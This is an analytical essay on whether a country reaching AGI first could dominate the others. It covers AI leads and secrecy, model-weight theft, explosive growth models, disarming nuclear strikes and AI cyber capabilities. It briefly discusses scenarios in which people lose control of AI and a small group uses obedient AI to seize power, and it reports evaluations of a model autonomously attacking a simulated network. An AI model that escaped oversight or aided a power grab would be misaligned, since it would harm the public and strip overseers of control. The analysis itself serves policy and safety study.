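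In both cases the rivals knew it could be done, so they could concentrate on one approach rather than many. If a leader kept a breakthrough entirely hidden, rivals would lack that clue. They could still find the same idea, since they read much of the same earlier research and face the same problems, but they would probably take longer.

People carry ideas between companies, and secrecy can only partly prevent it. An employee who leaves will remember which experiments failed, and that can save a rival months of work. American companies can usually outbid Chinese ones for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. American companies lose good recruits as a result, but fewer people will go back to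 China with inside knowledge. A leading company could further slow the spread of ideas by dividing its research so that few people know the whole method, though this would also slow the research.

Theft of model weights differs from every other channel because it cuts the lag to zero at once. The weights are the model's trained parameters, stored as a file. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the entire training process, but will fall behind again without the ability to build the next model, which takes chips, data and know-how that the file does not contain.

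Withholding a model from customers does little to stop theft, because the model file is still on the company's servers. Preventing theft depends on the company's security, including against its own staff. ChinaTalk lists spies among the ways Chinese companies could benefit from American work, but there is little public evidence on how often spies succeed.

Reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. Negele and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, a follower who waits two years needs an eighth of the compute the leader used. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. Running costs fall as well. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek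 V4 Pro cost 28 cents, at list prices.

Cheap models that match last year's best matter most when a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm or good. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A rival does not need the world's best model to do this. Secrecy would slow followers, because they would have to find more of the efficiency gains themselves, but it would not stop them.

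### Would secrecy make a lead last?

Leaders made this record while selling access to their models, so it is poor evidence about a leader who hides everything. It also doesn't show that leads in AI are short-lived by nature, as some people conclude, because a rival can stay a few months behind for years. Chinese companies have been months behind since 2023 without once taking the lead on Epoch AI's index.

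Some evidence supports the opposite claim, that a leader could break the pattern by keeping its work secret and secure. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match it. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 the whole time. ChinaTalk's estimate also implies that China's lag would roughly double if it could no longer benefit from following the leader.

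Keeping algorithms secret for longer would lengthen the lead. Suppose the leader's algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, while those of a rival cut off from its ideas become only 1.7 times as efficient, which is half the progress on a logarithmic scale. After three years, the leader's algorithms are 4.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If the rival's compute also grows fivefold a year, it needs about nine months to make up that difference. Adding this to ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months gives a lead of just under two years. The sum counts some copied methods twice, but the true lead could be longer if AI sped up the leader's own research.

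Secrecy could plausibly turn a lead of six months into one of a year or two, but a single theft could erase that lead. A company that sold no access to its best model would also lose revenue that now helps pay for data centres, and would probably need government money to replace it. Outsiders would lose track of the gap, because public tests would compare new Chinese models with old American ones, and the American lead would appear to shrink while it was growing.

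The third step of the near-term argument is that one state keeps its lead. A lead of about six months has perhaps a 70 percent chance of lasting, as assumed earlier. But Aschenbrenner thought a lead might need to be one to three years long to be decisive. Keeping a lead of at least a year would require much more secrecy than companies practise now, a continuing advantage in chips and no successful theft, so a chance of about 40 percent seems more reasonable. With the other steps unchanged, the chance that the whole argument holds falls from about 11 percent to about 6 percent.

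## Could the first country with AGI outgrow the rest of the world?

A country could come to dominate the others peacefully if its economy grew much faster than theirs for long enough. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew by 10 percent a year while everyone else grew by 2 percent, it would produce half of world output after about 15 years and three-quarters after about 29. No rich country has kept up that pace, so the argument depends on AGI changing how growth works.

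### Why machine workers could speed up growth

In a rich economy, people are the scarce input. A company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study, describes this with a standard equation in which AI agents can stand in for workers:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + wM))^0.65

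Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. H is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents, and w is the number of people one agent can replace. Without agents, doubling capital raises output by only 27 percent, because the workforce stays the same size. If capital and the workforce both double, output doubles.

A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Data centres and robots take much less time to build, and a country could pay for each new batch with the output of the last one. AI agents can also do research, which raises productivity (A). Output then more than doubles each time capital and the workforce double, so growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

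Outgrowing the rest of the world requires machines that replace physical labour as well as office work, so a country with AGI would still have to build robots.

### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson set out the case for one country outgrowing the rest in August 2025, in an article for Forethought that he called speculative and tentative. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. An economy twice as big as its rival stays twice as big. But if growth is superexponential, the bigger economy also grows faster, and its lead widens even though both economies follow the same rule. A simple version of the rule is:

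dY/dt = aY²

The left side is the output added per unit of time, and a is a constant. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of aY, so an economy that is twice as big grows at twice the rate. An economy that starts at size Y0 follows this path:

Y = Y0 / (1 − a × Y0 × t)

For two economies that start at 2 and 1, the ratio between them is 2(1 − at) / (1 − 2at).

| at | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio with equal exponential growth |
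|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2 |

When *at* reaches 0.5, the formula makes the larger economy infinite, which cannot happen. Factories need energy, raw materials and time to build, and technology will eventually run into physical limits, so the equation can describe growth only for a while. Suppose both economies have to stop growing at 100. The larger one reaches that limit when *at* is 0.49 and the smaller one when *at* is 0.99. The leader would have a huge advantage in between, but after that the two economies would be equal.

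Davidson thinks a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, where there is far more energy than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. If a country had 90 percent of world output when large-scale space industry became possible, it might claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep that share after growth stopped. He leaves open whether a country with only 60 percent of output could take nearly everything by moving first. Other states would have good reason to stop either attempt, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims in space, though a dominant state might ignore it.

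### Trade and copying

The two economies in the example don't trade. If countries trade freely, their combined size determines how fast they grow, so a United States with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow a bloc with the other 75 percent. Davidson concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output.

He finds it plausible that AI could take the United States past that mark, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The comparison only makes sense for the ratio of the US economy to the rest of the world, since a 25 percent share can't grow eightfold. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of world output. But Britain started with a far smaller share, and its rise took generations. A bloc is an easier route to half of world output, since the United States and its allies together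 already produce more than that.

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

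Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology others had already developed. A leader can keep an algorithm secret, but once it sells robots or phones abroad, rivals can take them apart to learn how they work.

The leading country's companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. AI that can design a better robot is worth most to someone with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. An American AI system might direct workers in a German plant to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the plant's business, the plant might keep most of the gains. The German government could also tax those gains.

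To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run and might shift the business to Chinese companies. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort and conflict with many American values. He thinks it could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the economy or, more likely, if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

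Copying may help followers less if the leader's technology advances fast enough. A team of human engineers might need a year to take apart a new robot and learn to make it. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than today's, the copy would be obsolete by then. A follower with AI almost as good as the leader's could copy much faster, so this argument is strongest when the leader's AI is also far ahead. A lead of about six months would put it that far ahead only with very rapid feedback in AI research, which has about a one in three chance by an earlier section's estimate.

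A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that endangers its own members. If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away. Relying on a shared ideology seems optimistic for an alliance that might last decades.

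Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world, and calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need more physical capital than everyone else combined, and the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, so the company would need nine years. Its rivals would almost certainly have similar AI long before then. He later added that faster doubling becomes more plausible if AI has first improved its own software a great deal.

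Overall, he concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it tried hard to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would try or whether it would succeed.

### How much growth do economists expect?

Estimates of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to a new industrial revolution every few years. The review *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls predictions of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive".

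At the low end, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 percent to US GDP over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* That is at most about 0.16 percentage points a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that he expects AI to struggle with tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. His estimate is for AI that remains limited in this way, so it is weak evidence about AGI.

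The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, examines whether AI could separate leading economies from the others as the industrial revolution did. The studies it collects all assume that AI replaces only some human labour, and their estimates range from about 1 percent of extra GDP to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. For comparison, the report cites a figure of 14 percent for the whole information technology revolution. It also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent *a year*. At that rate, the economy would be 41 times bigger after ten years, whereas an extra 45 percent over ten years is an extra 3.8 percent a year.

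The Council notes that AI investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and thinks this seems to rule out the lowest estimates. The figure isn't enough to rule them out, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever makes good use of it, and a construction boom can end.

Sytsma compared a world where AI agents can fully replace workers with one where AI remains a tool. He ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, varying the assumptions about how capable and cheap the agents are. Growth averaged 5.8 percent a year with agents and 2.0 percent with tools, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points.

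A few extreme runs raise the averages considerably. By 2045 the economy with agents is on average 3.6 times as big as the one with tools, but a growth difference of 2.6 points would make it only about 1.7 times as big. The most important assumption is how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma varies it a thousandfold and acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for the range. He also assumes that someone has solved the problem of controlling AI, that the transition costs nothing, and that agents are perfect substitutes for people. These assumptions all push the result up, so 3.8 points is better read as a generous estimate for this kind of model than as a forecast.

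Models of explosive growth project even higher rates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quantifies two well-known scenarios. In its version of one by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines take over all work within 20 years, and annual growth rises steadily from about 2 percent to 18 percent. Aschenbrenner suggested that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, and that the economy could perhaps double several times a year.

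Most economists expect far slower growth than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts of around 2 percent. They gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even if that happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, with a typical 80 percent interval of 1.0 to 7.0 percent.

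The economists gave sensible reasons for caution, including the decades electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Still, 3.5 percent growth seems low for a world that has had such robots for twenty years. It would mean that replacing most human labour gave the United States about the growth it had in the 1990s. Their forecast for the ordinary case deserves more weight than their forecast for the rapid case, because the historical record they rely on is least relevant to the rapid one.

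We can turn these growth rates into a test of whether one country could outgrow the rest. For a country to go from a quarter of world output to half, its size relative to everyone else has to triple:

years = ln(3) / ln(leader's growth factor / others' growth factor)

The table counts years from when the leader reaches the growth rate shown. It assumes that this rate then stays constant, and that the rest of the world grows at 2 percent and gains nothing from AI.

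| Estimate | What AI replaces | Leader's annual growth | Years to half of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, upper figure | A small share of tasks | 2.16% | About 700 |
| Economists' rapid scenario | Most tasks, with slow adoption | 3.5% | 75 |
| Sytsma, average with agents | All labour, in varying amounts | 5.8% | 30 |
| Korinek and Suh, after 20 years | All labour | 18% | 7.5 |
| Aschenbrenner | All labour, plus very fast research | 30% | 4.5 |
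| Hanson | All labour | 45% | 3 |

An economic takeover within a decade or so would therefore require growth well above 10 percent a year. At Sytsma's average growth rate, it would take until the middle of the century, even if no other country ever got AI agents.

### What could hold growth down?

The best-developed argument against explosive growth is that an economy depends on its weakest links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, assume that all tasks are essential and that a huge amount of one can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and its output is:

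Y = 10 / (1/y1 + 1/y2 + ... + 1/y10)

Here y1 to y10 are the amounts of each task done. If each is 1, output is 1. If AI does unlimited amounts of five tasks for free, their terms drop to zero, but output only doubles. If AI does this for nine tasks, output rises tenfold. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output rises fourfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Output becomes unlimited only if AI takes over the tenth task too.

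Jones and Tonetti estimate that most of the productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 came from giving machines new tasks. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, 87 percent of that growth would not have happened. When they extend the historical pattern into the future, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

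Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, objects that automation will come much earlier. It puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040 and predicts at least 30 percent. The objection has some force here, because the near-term argument already assumes AGI by 2031, and AGI would automate most cognitive tasks faster than the computer industry has automated anything. But plumbing, nursing and construction would remain weak links until robots could do them, and for growth to reach 30 percent by 2040, that would have to happen within nine years of AGI.

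*Some Simple Economics of AGI* notes that the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes machines eventually take over every task that limits growth. His model therefore differs from the weak-links model mainly on when, or whether, the last of these tasks is automated. Even with weak links, a country that made nine of the ten tasks free before anyone else would be at least ten times as rich as before, which is easily enough to outgrow its rivals.

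Physical limits apply even if machines can do every job. An economy that grows 30 percent a year for ten years becomes almost 14 times as big, and would need almost 14 times as much energy if each unit of output took as much as it does now. Software and better designs could reduce that amount, but power stations, mines and chip factories take years to build. Sytsma's model has no explicit energy limit, though he cites a projection that AI data centres alone could need 327 gigawatts by 2030. Davidson expects that sufficiently advanced technology could double physical infrastructure in weeks. No industrial economy has grown nearly that fast, so his own estimate of a doubling in about a year is a safer guide for the first decade after AGI, and even that may be too fast.

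Rules and official procedures would slow growth as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that during the Covid pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Fast growth would require thousands of decisions about factories, power lines and medicines, and neighbours or competitors would contest many of them. A government that badly wanted to win could waive its rules, as democracies have done in wartime. But if robots were putting millions of voters out of work, it might tighten them instead.

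Rivals could also interfere, a possibility that Davidson deliberately sets aside. Some might consider starting a war, but they wouldn't have to. If the leader depended on foreign minerals or chipmaking machines, suppliers could raise their prices, or refuse to sell and wait for a follower to offer a better deal. A company like ASML would lose little by waiting six months. These tactics would work badly against a leader that already had half of the world economy, so rivals would have to use them early, possibly before they knew they needed to.

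To reach half of world output within 20 years of AGI, the United States would have to grow by almost 8 percent a year while the rest of the world stayed at 2 percent. There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that AGI makes such growth possible. If it does, there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the leader keeps most of the growth to itself, since its own companies would be working against it. Together these give about a one in eight chance that a single country with AGI outgrows the rest of the world. These are rough judgements, and the chance is higher for a bloc of allies.

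The fourth step of the near-term argument, that a lead converts into wealth and military force, does not require the leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. A few extra points of growth would pay for a much larger armed force, so 70 percent remains a reasonable probability for this weaker claim. If AGI could decide the balance of power only through economic dominance, the probability that the whole argument holds would fall from about 11 percent to about 2 percent.

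### Power could shift before GDP does

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that GDP is a poor warning sign, because the decisive change could come years before growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, yet world output was still growing at roughly its old pace. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Someone watching only world output would have noticed the change after the Europeans had already taken control.

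AI could likewise have large military or political effects before it has large economic ones, because the economic effects need wide adoption and the others may not. Millions of companies have to reorganise their work before AI raises national output much, and official statistics can miss the early stages because the time and money spent on reorganising often don't count as investment. But a single agency could use one AI system to break into an enemy's networks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI because every link has to improve, but may bring the dangers forward because an attacker has to break only one.

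Kokotajlo was writing mainly about when people might lose control of AI, and he warns against relying heavily on the historical comparison. European conquest also took centuries and owed much to disease and local allies, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in AI. Unlike Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano expects growth to accelerate before any loss of control. He thinks companies will develop AI products so quickly that one generation of AI can have large economic effects before a much better one arrives.

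Christiano's view is most plausible if AI improves steadily and companies can use it with little reorganisation. The evidence so far supports Kokotajlo on one point, since AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on output. Economic growth of 2 or 3 percent a year is therefore weak evidence that the balance of power is stable. Chip production, robot production and data-centre construction would probably reveal a coming surge earlier than GDP, but they would not reveal a secret weapon.

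## Could AGI give one state military supremacy over nuclear-armed rivals?

North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the US population, but no American president is likely to invade it, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. To gain supremacy over a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to destroy or disable the rival's weapons before the rival could fire them, or build a defence that stops nearly all of them. No state today could confidently do either against Russia or the United States.

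### The case for supremacy

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make both possible. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that billions of automated scientists could make a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. Better sensors could then locate even the quietest submarines. Swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces on enemy soil, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

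He usually has a lead of one to three years in mind, but adds that a lead of only a few months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Robot factories and billions of drones would take longer than that to build, so the claim about months depends mostly on hacking, which needs no new factories and which he thinks could shut down a rival's armed forces.

Analysts at RAND take a similar possibility seriously without predicting it. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example, from a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, is an AI so good at finding flaws in computer defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". Such a strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack, which is much less than depriving it of its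 nuclear weapons.

Mitre also describes a broader shift, in which AGI changes whether hiders beat finders and whether large numbers beat precision. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines these contests with his RAND colleagues. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their example of 300 excellent robot fighter jets, each with a nine-to-one advantage in combat, against 950 cheaper ones. A model of attrition from the First World War, Lanchester's square law, gives:

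fighting strength = quality × number²

The excellent jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the cheap ones have 1 × 950² = 902,500. The cheap force wins, with about 300 aircraft left. The number of aircraft is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

AI makes large numbers of aircraft affordable by removing the pilot. RAND's analysts estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robot fighter resembling the experimental American Valkyrie. For the same money, a country could buy 4.7 times as many robot fighters, which by the square law could beat aircraft 22 times as good. The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, so the real benefit of numbers is usually smaller. That benefit would also go to whichever country can build the most aircraft, which may not be the one with the best AI.

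Faster planning is a less dramatic advantage. In a traditional headquarters, people collect, compare and interpret reports by hand, in sequence. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that AI redistributes this work between people and machines. Negele and colleagues add that better planning, logistics and production could let a state field more forces from the same resources. But Burdette's team doubts that one brilliant AI general would direct everything, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not.

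### What does the Gulf War show?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the value of a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

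Critics of the comparison, as summarised by Negele and colleagues, say that Iraq also lost because its army had poor training, morale and command, and because it had no allies. We can't tell from the war how much each factor contributed. A better army with the same equipment would probably still have lost, while inflicting much heavier losses on the coalition. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, draws a similar lesson from the Iraq War of 2003. He expects AGI to widen the gap between advanced and backward armed forces, but to bring smaller gains against an advanced opponent.

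Even if technology explains the whole result, a short lead in AI would not reproduce it. If a century of progress took ten years, a six-month lead would equal five years of military technology. Matching the coalition's 20-to-30-year advantage would take a lead of two to three years. To gain 25 years in six months, military research would have to run at 50 times its normal speed, and the leader would still have to build the weapons.

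Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

### What would a disarming strike require?

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. The largest nuclear powers protect theirs with several kinds of launcher. Submarines hide in the ocean, some missiles move on trucks, and bombers can take off at short notice. A command system carries the order to fire.

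An attacker would have to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons almost simultaneously, since any it missed could be launched within minutes. Submarines are hard to find. Mobile launchers may be easier to find, but they can drive away before a missile arrives. Disabling the command system could prevent every launch at once, but some weapons could still be used without it. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

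The chance of complete success falls quickly as the number of launchers grows. If the attacker has a chance p of destroying each of n launchers, and the outcomes are independent:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − p^n

For 100 launchers, this gives:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
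| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

A single surviving submarine can be enough to deter an attack. An American Ohio-class submarine, for example, carries up to 20 missiles, each able to hold several warheads.

Even a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher is very hard to achieve. If the attacker has to find, track, hit and destroy a launcher, and each step works 99 percent of the time, the chance of destroying that launcher is only 96 percent. The chance of destroying all 100 is then less than 2 percent. Small arsenals are much more exposed. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, a country with ten launchers has only about a 10 percent chance of keeping at least one.

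These figures assume that finding one submarine doesn't help the attacker find the next, and a single breakthrough in detection would break that assumption. Suppose all 100 launchers are submarines, and a new sensor has a 99 percent chance of exposing every one of them and a 1 percent chance of exposing none. Each submarine still has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that at least one survives drops from 63 percent to 1 percent, which is the chance that the sensor fails and all 100 survive.

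Using several kinds of launcher protects a state against a single breakthrough in detection, since a sensor that finds submarines won't find missile trucks in a forest. If submarines, trucks and bombers each require a separate breakthrough, and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all three work is 73 percent. AI could weaken this protection if one system became good enough at combining satellite, radar and sonar data to find all three.

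Missile defence would let the attacker miss a few launchers. Suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, each launcher carries one warhead, and the defence stops 90 percent of the remaining warheads. The defence then reduces the chance that at least one warhead gets through from 63 percent to about 10 percent. The chance would be higher if each launcher carried several warheads.

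Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 percent of some 300 drones and missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional weapons, but if all of them had carried nuclear warheads, about three warheads would have got through.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that rivals would respond as their deterrents became vulnerable, and that they have many countermeasures, some of which need no AGI. A state worried about hackers can isolate its command system more strictly from outside networks. If submarines became easy to detect at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. If missile defence improved, rivals could turn to missiles that change course unpredictably, or to weapons other than missiles.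 Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

His other main argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, which would require thousands of machines and people to work together correctly on the first attempt. An AGI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would depend on guesses about the enemy's forces and about undiscovered faults. As the table above shows, if an AI estimated the chance of destroying each launcher at 99.9 percent and the true figure was 99 percent, the risk of retaliation would be 63 percent instead of 10 percent.

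Deception would add to the attacker's uncertainty. In *Military Deception*, a War on the Rocks article, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) proposed "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. Such a machine might coordinate decoys and fake radio traffic, or slip artificial-looking signals into real messages so that the enemy can't learn to tell real from fake. Expensive sensors would then collect data that neither people nor AI could interpret. Burdette and his colleagues also expect AI to increase the fog of war.

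They also point out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Fearon cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist, that the tracking problem in a disarming strike is beyond any possible computer. This mathematical argument seems weaker than the others. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van with many stops is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies find good routes because a nearly perfect answer will do. A disarming strike leaves much less room for error, and the enemy is trying to make the problem harder. But the difficulty then comes mostly from decoys and missing data, and better sensors could supply some of that data.

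Fearon's case is weakest on timing. A state can send its bombers into the air within minutes, but a new class of submarine takes more than a decade to design and build. If the leading state developed a new sensor in secret, a rival might also discover the threat too late to respond. Fearon would answer that the leading state couldn't be sure the sensor worked, and that a rational government would be very unlikely to risk losing several cities by relying on it. That argument is persuasive for a government that feels secure, but less so in a crisis where each side expects the other to strike first, which Fearon considers the more likely route to war.

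He also admits an exception in conventional war. If one side's AI could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors, that side could gain a great advantage, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic.

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than its lesser interests. Fearon compares war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea's leader would accept a very high risk of nuclear war to stay in power but a much lower one to keep a disputed island, so a state with AGI might be able to take the island with better conventional forces. A long series of such gains could give that state hegemony without it disarming any rival's nuclear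 weapons.

### Can a more intelligent army simply outthink its enemy?

Intelligence helps less against an opponent who deliberately acts unpredictably. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by flipping a coin, even a perfect intelligence will guess right only half the time. Its sensors may reveal the choice once the troops start to move, but then it needs forces close enough to respond.

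Weisiger adds that brilliant plans usually involve a gamble. Germany defeated France in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes while the Allies sent their forces into the Low Countries. If the Allies had recognised the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the German army. An AGI might be better at identifying the best gamble, but the gamble could still fail. Current AI also makes strange mistakes, and an enemy would look for similar weaknesses in a military AGI.

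Speed is probably the more valuable advantage. Drone swarms that react faster than people could overwhelm local defences, and Weisiger accepts that this would change war dramatically. But he thinks many of the gains from speed will arrive well before AGI, so the first country to get AGI may not be the only one to benefit from them. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to new countermeasures, from targeted jamming to simple nets. Any system that gives one side an edge also becomes the other side's main target, so an army would constantly have to replace its best machines, and thinking faster would not make the replacements arrive sooner.

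Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional war once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better targeting would make them easier to hit. That seems right for land war between equals, but it is less relevant if only one side has AGI. Early users of new technology sometimes win territory, as when Azerbaijan's skilled use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

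### What did the American nuclear monopoly achieve?

If sole possession of a revolutionary weapon automatically brought supremacy, the years of the American atomic monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, should show it.

The Soviet Union mostly did not yield to the United States while only the Americans had nuclear weapons. In 1946 it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air, and he lifted the blockade after eleven months. The American monopoly may have discouraged him from attacking Western Europe, but we don't know whether he ever wanted to.

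The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The Soviets tested their first in August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely. The bomb was a close copy of an American design that spies had supplied. The United States could perhaps have stopped the Soviet programme by going to war, but chose not to.

The American nuclear monopoly is only one case, and the advantage it gave was smaller than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences. Superintelligence might also be easier to use, because a president who would not destroy Moscow to preserve a monopoly might agree to sabotage a rival's computers without killing anyone. Having the bomb did little to help American scientists invent better weapons, whereas superintelligence could invent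 them directly and might widen the leader's advantage every month.

The political part of the lesson from nuclear weapons applies better to AGI. Nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Weisiger therefore doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a state win everyday disputes. More recently, the United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not establish the governments it wanted. AI surveillance and robot police might make an occupation easier, though Weisiger expects suspicion of AI propaganda to harden resistance.

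### What can present AI systems do?

The best public evidence on AI hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025. The Decoder reports in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

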